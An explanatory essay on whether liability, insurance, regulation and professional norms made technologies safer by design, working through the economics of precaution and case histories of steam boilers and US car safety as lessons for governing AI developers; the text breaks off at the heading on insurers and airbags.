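# Do Social Incentives Make Technologies Safer by Design? Lessons from Boilers, Cars, Aircraft, Nuclear Power, Software and Social Media for AI

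## How an incentive can change a design

A social incentive is any reward or penalty from other people that a maker can expect for a design choice, whether through sales, lawsuits, insurance terms, regulation, reputation or the judgment of fellow engineers. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over how much these incentives improve product safety. Machines may have become safer because people penalized the sale of dangerous ones, or because engineers learned to build better machines, which firms would have sold under almost any set of laws. The histories of steam boilers, cars, aircraft, nuclear reactors, software and social media offer evidence on this question. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because proposals to make AI developers liable, to license them or to require them to insure all assume that outside pressure can change what a developer builds.

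Safety can come from the product or from the person using it. A lawnmower, for example, sometimes throws stones. The owner can clear the stones before mowing, which is care in use. The manufacturer can instead fit a shield that stops thrown stones. This is design safety, meaning protection built into the product, and it works even when the owner forgets to clear the lawn. Both approaches reduce injuries, so a fall in injuries does not by itself show that any manufacturer changed anything.

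### Who can put pressure on a designer

Buyers can push manufacturers toward safer designs if they understand what they are buying. Suppose a $25 guard on a chainsaw would save its owner $100 in expected injuries. An owner who knows this will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer will fit the guard without legal pressure. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives this example and describes cases of buyers deserting a product. The painkiller Tylenol fell from 35% of its market to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Its maker switched to tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons, and its share recovered to 24%. Buyers respond to the risk they believe exists, and they may be wrong. Audi's US sales dropped 69% after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated on their own, but a US study later attributed the acceleration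 to driver error.

Buyers often have no way to judge how safe a product is. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, gives the example of a defect that doubles the chance of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Almost no owner of either the good or the bad product will be injured, so owners can't tell from their own experience which is safer. The risk of cancers that appear decades later is even harder to judge. And even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay for protecting somebody else. Economists call harm to people who are neither maker nor buyer, such as the neighbour hit by the stone, an externality.

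Courts can make up for some of this. Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm its product causes, even if it was not careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Much US law on product design is close to negligence, because the usual test for a design defect is whether a different design would have been safer at a reasonable cost. A court that finds such a defect holds that the whole product line, not just one faulty item, was unreasonably dangerous. Liability can influence designers only if victims know what hurt them, find the firm responsible and prove the cause. Geistfeld notes that injured people often cannot tell before they sue whether the product was reasonably safe, and that the expense of finding out lets some makers of bad designs escape liability. Lawyers are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that the benefits of product liability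 justify its costs, while Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defend it in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*.

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to prevent them. It can charge risky customers more, leave them part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the drop in care that follows when someone else will bear the loss. Whether it makes customers more or less careful overall depends heavily on what the insurer can observe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that an insurer can verify a safety device cheaply but may not know how well a power company trains its operators. If that is right, insurance should be better at changing equipment than behaviour, which makes it especially relevant to design. Insurers sometimes fund the engineering themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by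 Insurance Work*, describes US car insurers jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours compulsory cover for AI developers, and so has a stake in the argument, but the paper gives plenty of room to cases where insurers underpriced risk or helped clients avoid blame.

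Regulators have two advantages over all of these. They can act before anyone gets hurt, and their rules can bind a firm with no money as well as a rich one. But they often know less than the firms they oversee, they run short of money, and an industry may capture them. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) reduces the choice between courts and regulators to four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anyone would actually sue them, and what each system costs to run. Because regulators know too little and lawsuits miss some offenders, neither gets precaution right alone. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that a society generally does best to use both.

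The remaining source of incentives is peers. A professional norm is a standard of conduct that practitioners expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. In self-regulation, an industry or profession writes such standards down and enforces them on its own members. Peers often understand a design better than any judge or inspector could, but they need to be able to see each other's work and impose a serious penalty, such as exclusion or a ruined career. Firms have a selfish reason to police one another when the public judges a whole industry by its worst member. However, the theoretical models that Trout reviews suggest that reputation disciplines firms less as competition increases.

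### The arithmetic of precaution

Economists have a standard model of how a maker decides on precautions, and Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out compactly. Let *x* be what the maker spends on precaution, *h* the harm an accident would do, and *p(x)* the chance of the accident, which falls as *x* rises. The total cost to everyone, precautions and expected accidents together, is

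*x* + *p(x)h*.

The level of spending that minimizes this total is *x\**. At that level, one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm, and spending beyond it costs more than it saves.

Strict liability makes the firm bear the full cost of precautions and accidents, so a firm that cares only about money will choose *x\**. In principle, negligence produces the same precautions if courts set reasonable care at *x\**. A firm that spends less then pays for its accidents, while a firm that spends *x\** pays for none and gains nothing by spending more.

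A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm and its cause, but a court applying negligence must also work out *x\**, which can mean estimating the accident rate of a design that nobody built. Shavell adds that courts have trouble including research and development in the standard of care. A firm that uses the best design now available can therefore escape liability for negligence even if it spends nothing on finding a better one. Under strict liability the same firm keeps paying for the accidents that remain, so it has a reason to look for a better design.

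An invented example shows how the incentive works and how it fails. A firm sells a machine that has a 2% chance of causing a $100 million accident. A $1 million design change would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $2 million to $500,000, a saving of $1.5 million for an outlay of $1 million, so the change is plainly worth making. Whether the firm makes it depends on how much of the harm the firm expects to pay for. With strict liability, the sums look like this:

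| The firm's position | Expected payments without the fix | Expected payments with it | Saving | Makes the $1 million fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full every time | $2 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Has only $40 million in assets | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Pays in full, but in only half of cases | $1 million | $0.25 million | $0.75 million | No |

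The firm with $40 million is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, so part of the threat of liability has no effect on it. Shavell illustrates this with a person who has $30,000 and will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. A large company can also be judgment-proof if the possible accident is large enough, such as a power company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. A liability cap, which is a legal limit on what a maker or operator must pay after an accident, has the same effect on a firm of any size. If the cap were $40 million, even the richest firm in the example would keep its $1 million.

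A negligence rule works somewhat better than strict liability for firms with few assets. If the rule treats the fix as reasonable care, a firm that makes the fix avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability the fix only makes a payment less likely. On the numbers above, a firm needs about $67 million in assets for the fix to pay for itself under strict liability, but only $50 million under negligence. The $40 million firm declines the fix under either rule.

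The firm in the last row has enough money to pay but often escapes liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the disappearing defendant problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. It can arise because victims cannot trace the harm, because the harm may take thirty years to appear, or because each victim has lost too little to hire a lawyer. The textbook remedy is to raise damages to *h/q*, where *q* is the fraction of cases in which injurers pay. Here the firm would owe $200 million each time it was made to pay, which would return its expected saving from the fix to $1.5 million. But this works only if the firm has $200 million. A firm with $100 million would lose everything it owned in half of cases, and the fix would still save it only $0.75 million. Limited assets and escape from liability therefore compound each other, and they are most likely to occur together when the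 harm is enormous and hard to trace.

Compulsory insurance could lead the $40 million firm to make the fix, provided the insurer can see the fix and price it. If the government requires the firm to carry the full $100 million of cover, a fair premium is $2 million a year without the fix and $500,000 with it, taking the accident odds as annual and ignoring the insurer's own costs. The firm then saves $1.5 million a year by making the fix, so it does. If the insurer cannot tell the two machines apart, it charges the same premium for both, and the firm saves nothing and has less incentive to make the fix than it had without insurance. The government has to require full cover because the firm would be unlikely to buy it by choice, when three-fifths of the premium would go towards losses that the firm could never be made to pay.

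### The rival explanation

The argument so far depends on somebody having already discovered the fix, worked out its price and learned that it cuts the risk to 0.5%. The rival explanation of safer technology starts with how people gain this knowledge. On this account, engineers learn from failures, and materials and instruments improve. People also grow richer and will pay more to avoid injury. Firms adopt safer designs as these become cheap, and legislators and courts then ratify what the better firms were already doing.

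In the model, a fall in the price of a fix can change a design even if the law stays the same. If better tooling cut the price from $1 million to $500,000, the $40 million firm would make the change because it stands to save $600,000. If a new safety statute took effect in the same year, people would probably credit the statute for the change.

Legal pressure alone evidently does not guarantee a better product. Polinsky and Shavell report that the fatal accident rate of small US aircraft had been falling for years before manufacturers' liability costs rose about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, and that it fell more slowly afterwards. Lawsuits against makers of the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine's safety did not change over that time.

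Still, accident rates are a poor way to tell whether liability makes products safer. Geistfeld points out that they also change with technology, the mix of products on sale and who uses them, so a real effect of liability could easily be hidden in the totals. This weakens arguments from accident rates, whether they are used to credit the law or to dismiss it. Firms' own accounts give a different picture. In a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at large US companies, which Geistfeld considers probably the most reliable of its kind, over half said their companies had added safety features because of liability, and about a fifth said their companies had held back new products for the same reason. But executives may misremember why a design changed, or prefer one explanation to another.

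### Telling the two apart

Researchers can estimate the effect of an incentive using a natural experiment, a change in law or ownership that affects some products and not others. New knowledge should reach both groups, so comparing them helps separate its effect from that of the change. Suppose accidents fall by 30% among firms under a new rule and by 20% among similar firms outside it. The 20% is the fall that knowledge, wealth and everything else the groups share would have produced anyway, and the remaining 10 percentage points are the estimated effect of the rule. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It is valid only if accidents in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. It can also underestimate a rule's effect on design, because a manufacturer that redesigns a product for one market may sell the new version everywhere, which improves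 the comparison group too.

In 2001, Texas created a clean test of judgment-proofness by requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Until then, small drillers could avoid paying for such damage through bankruptcy, while large ones mostly could not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of research by the economist Judson Boomhower, small drillers' violations of water protection rules dropped noticeably after the change, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. Better drilling technology would not explain a drop limited to small firms in the month the rule changed. But many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst records left the business, so part of the gain came from a change in who was drilling.

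Evidence on underground fuel tanks is more directly about equipment. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) uses differences in state policy to study what happens when private insurance replaces a government fund that pays for cleaning up leaks. The switch cut the frequency of leaks by more than 20%, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in one state over eight years. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed. However, the owners were choosing among existing tanks, so the improvement didn't require a new design.

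Invention is the harder test for incentives, because the rival explanation assumes that knowledge arrives independently of them. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied medical scanners after late 2009, when the press heavily covered accidents in which CT machines, which build images from X-rays, had given patients too much radiation. Using difference-in-differences on patents and US regulators' product clearances, they found that the alarm led firms to develop new technologies that reduced the radiation risk, and that more new products followed. So an incentive can sometimes produce the missing knowledge, and the two explanations are not entirely separate. CT scanners are a favourable case, because the harm was already public and specialist manufacturers had a definite problem to work on.

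We can apply this reasoning to a real technology by asking four questions. First, who bore the harm? Bystanders cannot punish a maker by buying from a competitor, as informed buyers can. Second, did anyone know of a safer design at the time, and at what price? If not, even a fully liable firm had no safer design to adopt, and pressure could at most make it worthwhile to look for one. Third, what pressure did people apply, and did it reach a firm that could pay and could not easily escape? Fourth, what changed in the product? The same lawsuit may lead to a warning label, a training course for operators and a shield over the blades, but only the shield makes the design safer.

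## Steam boilers: from a liability rule to inspection and an engineering code

Steamboat boilers were the first machines whose safety the US government regulated. Congress passed a law in 1838 that relied heavily on liability and another in 1852 that relied on inspection. Comparing steamboat safety on the western rivers before and after each law is therefore close to a test of that law. Neither law covered factory boilers, whose safety came to depend on an insurance company and later on a code that engineers wrote.

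### Why boilers burst

A working boiler holds water far above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and part of the water turns to steam almost at once. A gallon of water makes about 1,700 gallons of steam at atmospheric pressure, according to Scientific American, and this expansion wrecks the boat.

A boiler can burst because the pressure is too high or because the metal has become too weak to hold ordinary pressure. On the Mississippi and its tributaries, the usual cause was low water. A boat carried up to seven cylindrical iron boilers side by side, each with flues running through it that carried hot gas from the fire. The flues were safe only while water covered them. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fires going to avoid having to raise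 steam again. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives this as the reason most explosions happened at or near docks. Passengers made the water shortage worse by crowding to one side, which tilted the boat and drained the boilers on the higher side.

In the 1820s engineers knew that low water was dangerous but disagreed about why. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that fresh water entering a hot, dry boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure, which gave them reason to hesitate before refilling a boiler that was running low. Many rivermen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

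The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, offered a silver medal in 1827 for a way of making boilers safer, but nobody won it. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people, and the Treasury Secretary agreed to pay for experiments that the Institute estimated would cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first federal money for private research. The Institute's team built a small glass boiler to watch the water, and an iron one with gauges. They found that water did not split into explosive gases, and that injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure. They also burst boilers in a quarry by raising the pressure gradually, showing that a slow rise could be as deadly as a sudden one. A second group measured how iron and copper lose strength when heated.

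Some of the results applied directly to boiler design. French law required boilers to have plugs made of a metal alloy that would melt and release steam if the boiler overheated. The Institute found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plug unreliable, and that enclosing the alloy in a tube solved the problem. But the knowledge spread slowly. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and a Senate committee still put forward a version of the flashing theory in 1840. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

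### Two steamboat laws

The *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed well over a hundred people. Three months later, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels. The act made the explosion itself evidence of negligence in any lawsuit over a burst boiler unless the owner could show otherwise, so victims no longer had to discover what the crew had done wrong. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour.

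The Act also required a boiler inspection every six months, but it set no standard for passing and required no pressure test. The owner paid the inspector $5 each time. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in 1840 that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the boat, relying on the master's word that all was well, and that the law set no penalty for this. The committee also found that one of the Act's safety rules could increase the danger. Crews had to open the safety valve when the boat stopped, but if the pumps had stopped too, this drained the boiler faster.

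Hardly anyone used the liability rule. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to owners typically being judgment-proof. The Senate committee also complained of moral hazard, because insurance reduced the owners' risk but not the public's.

The law that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 was far more specific. Inspectors had to test every passenger steamer's boilers once a year by filling them with water and raising the pressure, which for high-pressure boilers meant one and a half times the working pressure. The stress in a cylindrical shell is the pressure times the radius divided by the plate's thickness, so a safe pressure depends on the boiler's dimensions. The Act took as its standard a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates, and allowed it 110 pounds per square inch. Makers had to use wrought iron and stamp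 each plate with the manufacturer's name and the iron's quality. Boats needed a reliable supply of water to the boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not", so they could not rely on pumps that stopped with the paddle wheels. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach.

Inspectors also licensed the engineers. The government paid the inspectors a salary, and any inspector who took a fee from an owner lost the job. Owners remained liable for harm caused by neglect or known defects, but the law no longer depended on lawsuits to find bad boilers.

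Langlois and colleagues estimated both the explosions and the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Their figures for the western rivers work out as follows:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–37, before the first Act | 49 | 453 | 2.4 | 20 | 189 |
| 1839–45, after the first Act | 61 | 450 | 5.9 | 10 | 77 |
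| 1846–52, before the second Act | 90 | 1,107 | 11.0 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–60, after the second Act | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 2 | 28 |

The halving of the explosion rate after 1838 is weak evidence that liability worked, because travel had been getting safer since at least 1825. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, and for the age and crowding of the boats, the 1838 Act had no measurable effect. The 1852 Act did have an effect, since there would have been about 130 explosions in 1853–60 if the earlier trend had continued, nearly three times the actual number. The explosion rate expected from the trend was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. So the Act seems to have brought forward by some years an improvement that was already partly on its way.

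Both laws followed unusually deadly years, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat even without them. The number of explosions is a better guide than the number of deaths, because one crowded boat can dominate a year's toll. Boats were also changing. In the years just before 1852, many owners fitted "doctor pumps", which kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was docked. Wrought iron replaced cast iron at the ends of the boilers. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, when manufacturers developed a glass that steam did not cloud. Until then, crews had judged the water level by opening small taps, which could mislead them by up to six inches when the water foamed.

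These improvements were gradual, but the explosion rate fell abruptly. When Langlois and colleagues tested false dates for the law, they found no effect for 1848 or 1850, and a weaker effect for 1854 and 1856 than for the actual date. Competition from railways doesn't explain the drop either, because river travel kept growing until 1857 and then levelled off, and the rates are adjusted for the amount of travel. A better test would compare passenger boats with the ferries, tugs and freight boats that the Act left out, but the estimates are for the western rivers as a whole.

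In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the historian John G. Burke presented this history as the failure of an unregulated system and the gradual triumph of federal regulation. Langlois and colleagues object that the system was never out of control, and suggest that the government may have done more good by paying for research than by regulating. That may be right about the years before 1852, but their statistics can't separate the effect of the research from everything else in the trend, whereas they do distinguish the effect of the Act. Officials also sometimes chose badly. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, recounts how the Treasury introduced a patented "safety guard" that working engineers resisted and that eventually failed.

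### The insurer that inspected

Boilers on land were a separate problem. In the 1850s a boiler exploded somewhere in the United States almost every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). Its founders were businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, who had been meeting since 1857 to discuss science. They reasoned that inspection would prevent explosions, that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection, and that an insurer that had to pay for explosions would inspect properly. They started the company in 1866. By April 1869 it had 2,500 boilers under its care, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*.

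This arrangement corrected the main fault of the 1838 law. A steamboat inspector collected $5 whether or not the boiler later burst, while Hartford lost money if its inspector passed a bad one. The company also saw far more boilers than any single owner or maker, and it used what it learned to write specifications. HSB says that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boiler design, manufacture and maintenance. This is the company's own account, but buyers had good reason to order a boiler that the insurer would accept.

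The company counted 365 explosions in 1897, about four times the yearly rate of the 1850s. Industry had grown enormously in the meantime, so the risk per boiler may well have fallen, but the raw counts can't show whether it did.

### Brockton and the boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since it was made in 1891. An inspector had examined the inside less than three months earlier and declared it safe.

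The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) blamed a hidden crack in a lap joint, where the edge of one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold the two together. Cracks start out of sight where the plates touch, and can run deep along the seam before they break through anywhere. *The Locomotive* was Hartford's own magazine and had a strong interest in calling the crack undetectable, but five boiler experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed that no known test would have found it. The fusible plug had not melted, which was good evidence that the boiler had enough water. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said the moral blame lay with whoever had devised that type of boiler.

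A safer design, the butt joint, already existed. Its plates meet edge to edge and riveted straps cover the seam, so the shell stays closer to a true circle and bends less at the joint as the pressure rises and falls. Lap joints were cheaper, and makers went on selling boilers with them even though engineers had known about the cracks for years.

Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907. Manufacturers had their own reason to want common rules, because a boiler built to satisfy one state might be illegal in the next. In *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903), Meier described how a committee of the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association had presented federal inspectors with a plan to rewrite the steamboat boiler law. As president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1911, Meier set up the committee that wrote a national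 code, which the society issued in 1914–15.

The code gave designers a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could work:

*P* = *Ste* / 5*R*

Here *S* is the strength of the plate material, *t* its thickness, *e* the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the solid plate's, and *R* the radius of the shell. The 5 is a safety factor, so the boiler could work at no more than a fifth of its calculated bursting pressure. The Brockton boiler had a radius of 36 inches and plates three-eighths of an inch thick. With steel of 55,000 pounds per square inch and a seam 70% as strong as the plate, both plausible values for the period, the formula allows about 80 pounds per square inch. A lap-joint boiler could therefore pass the calculation and still develop hidden cracks, so the code also prohibited lap joints along the length of larger shells. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners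 of old farm machinery, gives the slow growth of these cracks as the reason for the prohibition.

An engineering society cannot compel anyone to follow its rules, so states made the code compulsory by writing it into law. South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in 2005. Its text, which the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors reprinted, requires new boilers to follow the ASME code or another nationally recognized one and to carry a mark showing that they do. Owners must file proof of regular inspection, which can be an insurance certificate showing that the boiler passed. Insurers therefore do much of the checking. Their inspectors must pass an examination, but the state does not pay them.

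Deaths did not automatically produce such laws. The South Carolina bill was the twentieth attempt in 30 years, and it passed only after its sponsors exempted other pressure vessels, whose users had fought regulation. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes how explosions prompted repeated inquiries and calls for action but did not lead the government to introduce regular inspection of land boilers.

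### Inspection or better engineering?

Unlike a court, an insurer could inspect a boiler before anyone was hurt and refuse cover until the owner repaired it, without having to prove that anybody had been careless. Not needing that proof mattered a great deal at Brockton, because the evidence cleared the engineer and the maker had used a design that was standard in the trade. A negligence rule puts little pressure on makers to change a bad design that everyone uses. Boilers also suited insurers unusually well because an inspector could climb inside. Cyber insurers see much less of what they cover, which helps explain their weaker record.

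Yet Hartford insured the Brockton boiler for 14 years despite knowing that lap joints could crack. It could have charged more for such boilers or refused to insure them, but their owners could then try a competitor. The code avoided this problem because it applied to every maker who sold in a state that adopted it.

The rival explanation, that better materials and knowledge made boilers safer, is strongest for the river trade before 1852. Doctor pumps spread before any law required them, and no law could have produced a clear glass gauge before suitable glass existed. The explanation is weaker for the lap joint, because the danger was known and an alternative was on the market. Welding later replaced riveted seams completely, so engineering progress would probably have ended lap-joint explosions eventually. But the code stopped the sale of new lap-joint boilers years before that, at least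 in the states that enforced it.

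## Cars: sales, regulation, lawsuits and crash ratings

Engineers knew the danger of the steering column in American cars of the 1950s as well as boilermakers had known that of the lap joint. The column was a rigid pole running from the front of the car towards the driver's chest. In a head-on crash, the driver flew forward onto it while the crumpling front end drove it backwards. Safety engineers use the term "second collision" for the impact of the people inside against the car, a moment after the car hits something. Careful driving makes a crash less likely, but once one happens, only the design of the car can soften the second collision.

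The market should have been more likely to produce safe cars than safe steamboats, because most car buyers drive what they buy and carry their families in it. Steamboat owners bought the boilers, but passengers took much of the risk.

### Selling safety

Ford advertised safety in 1956. Its new cars had stronger door latches and a deep-dish steering wheel that kept the driver further from the column, and buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded instrument panel. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, Ford went back to advertising style and power, and Detroit's carmakers concluded that safety does not sell.

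One model year is weak evidence for that, since Chevrolet also had a popular new engine. But car buyers had trouble judging what a belt or a padded panel was worth to them. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, reviewed half a century of crash data for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. In 1960, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks that covered 662 billion miles, or one death for every 23 million miles. Someone driving 10,000 miles a year would take more than 2,000 years to drive that far.

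Kahane also estimated how dangerous the average vehicle on the road was, holding drivers, roads and medicine constant. On an index with 1955 set at 100, the danger was 99.6 in 1960. Five years of optional lap belts had made almost no difference, partly because few people bought or wore them.

Carmakers improved some parts without being forced to. During the 1960s they fitted better door locks and hinges, which keep people from being thrown out when a car rolls over, and wrote industry standards for them that the government later adopted. Kahane credits these improvements with saving about 42,000 lives by 2012. Buyers did not have to pay for the better locks and hinges as an option or fasten anything, which may be why they spread more readily than seat belts.

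### The steering column

Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Its most famous chapter attacked the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, but Nader argued more broadly that carmakers knew how to protect people in crashes and chose not to. General Motors (GM) hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law in September 1966 with almost no opposition.

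The Act authorized the government to set safety standards for every new car. In *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*, Babcock (1994) explains that these standards must be objective and specify performance. The car rules set a test and let makers choose how to pass it, whereas the boiler code had prohibited a particular joint.

The steering column test fires a block shaped like an adult torso at the wheel at 22 feet per second, about 15 miles per hour, and the force on the block may not exceed 2,500 pounds. A second test crashes the whole car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour, and the column may not move back more than five inches. Carmakers passed by replacing the rigid column with tubes that slide into one another. One sliding section, in the engine compartment, lets the front of the car crumple without pushing the wheel at the driver. Another, nearer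 the driver, contains a crushable part, such as mesh, that gives way at a controlled force and absorbs the energy of the driver's body.

Kahane describes how NHTSA measured the benefit of the new steering columns. It compared driver deaths with front-passenger deaths, because passengers rarely hit the steering column but share the driver's car, road and speed. Frontal crashes between 1975 and 1979 killed 2,119 drivers and 1,048 front passengers in cars of the 1966 model year, or about 2.02 drivers per passenger. In 1968 models, they killed 2,573 drivers and 1,463 front passengers, or 1.76 drivers per passenger. Relative to passenger deaths, driver deaths were 13% lower in the 1968 models. A second comparison, with drivers killed in side and rear crashes, gave 11%, and NHTSA settled on an average of 12.1%.

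Whether the rule deserves the credit is less clear. It took effect on 1 January 1968, but GM, Chrysler and American Motors had already put collapsible columns in all their North American cars for the 1967 model year, so they must have begun the engineering before the Act passed. In 1964 Congress had told the government to set safety standards for the cars it bought, and the 1968 rule largely copied one of those standards. The first official pressure therefore came from the government as a very large customer, though the makers could also foresee regulation.

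Light trucks and vans offer a better test, because the steering column rule did not cover them until September 1981. GM had collapsible steering columns in all its cars by 1967 but, according to Kahane, not in all its light trucks until 1973. Some other makers waited until the 1981 deadline. With the same knowledge, the industry took one or two model years to change its cars and up to 14 to change its trucks. Part of the delay had an engineering reason, since some large vans had nearly vertical columns that could not easily collapse towards the front, but this does not explain the delay for ordinary pickups.

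Head restraints followed the same pattern. Only 12% of 1968 cars had them, compared with 88% of 1969 models, and the rule for cars took effect in January 1969. Most American pickups lacked them until model years 1989 to 1992, when the government proposed and then enforced a rule for trucks. Most vans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), however, had suitable restraints by 1983 without a rule. Makers sometimes installed head restraints without being required to, but regulation worked fast and reached the models they had left out.

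### Lawsuits over crashworthiness

Until the late 1960s, a carmaker could argue that it had no duty to make its cars safe in a crash, because crashing was not their intended use. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1966. General Motors made the same argument after a head-on collision pushed the steering column of the Corvair Erling Larsen was driving into his head, but a different appeals court rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The court reasoned that carmakers know many of their cars will crash, so they must take reasonable care that the design does not cause needless injury in a crash. Other courts followed. Babcock writes that by the early 1970s any collision could lead to a lawsuit against the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer had done nothing to cause the collision.

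*Larsen* cannot explain the collapsible column, which was already compulsory in new cars when the court ruled, but the decision may have influenced much else. Kahn (1994), in *Regulation and Simple Arithmetic*, points out that modern product liability and federal safety rules arrived at about the same time. Anyone who compares cars from before and after will therefore credit the rules with whatever the lawsuits achieved. Courts often required more of carmakers than the federal standards did, and damages could far exceed the regulator's fines. Kahn concludes that fear of lawsuits would have led firms to meet most of the rules anyway.

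The trucks are evidence against that. Liability for unsafe design applied to pickups as much as to sedans, yet some truck makers kept rigid steering columns through a decade of crashworthiness suits, until a rule required them to stop. Lawsuits may have been a weaker incentive at first, because the doctrine was new and cases took years. But the hazard was known and the same makers already had a tested remedy in their cars, so conditions were about as favourable as they could be for liability to change the design.

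Babcock suggests that lawsuits might have so little effect on car design because engineers cannot derive a design rule from the verdicts. One plaintiff says the fuel tank should have been on the left side of the car, another says the right, and a third says either side would do but the rear was wrong. Juries accept each argument in some trials and reject it in others, without giving reasons. The verdicts also arrive years after the design is finished. Babcock was a lawyer at GM and had good reason to prefer regulators to juries. Inconsistent verdicts can still influence design, because a firm that expects to pay damages for burned passengers has a reason to move the tank even if juries disagree about where it should go. But Babcock's argument does help explain why carmakers built large compliance departments around the federal rules.

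The best-known lawsuit of the period concerned the Ford Pinto. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could push it onto bolts that punctured it. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been severely burned at 13. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million. According to the legend that grew up around the case, Ford left the car unchanged because it had calculated that paying for deaths was cheaper than an $11 repair.

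Ford did calculate that modifying 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost about $137 million, against $49.5 million for 180 deaths valued at $200,000 apiece, plus injuries and burned cars. "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, showed that Ford had prepared the calculation for NHTSA, to oppose a proposed rule about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, and that it had nothing to do with the Pinto's design. It covered the whole industry's vehicles, and the $200,000 figure came from NHTSA. It was an ordinary comparison of the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and the result depended on the value placed on a life. Any value above roughly $700,000 would have favoured the modification. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was typical of small cars, though its record in rear-end fires was worse than average.

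Schwartz did not clear Ford. The company's own crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and the trial evidence included fixes costing between a few dollars and about $15 a car. But the verdict did not produce the safer Pinto, because Ford had already changed the 1977 model to pass a new federal rear-impact test. In June 1978, as NHTSA was moving to force a recall, Ford recalled about 1.5 million older cars. The lawsuit mostly added publicity, which made the recall hard to resist. It is hard to say how many lives the changes saved. Kahane counts only technologies that measurably reduced deaths, and the fuel-tank rules of the 1970s are not among them.

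### Insurers and the airbag

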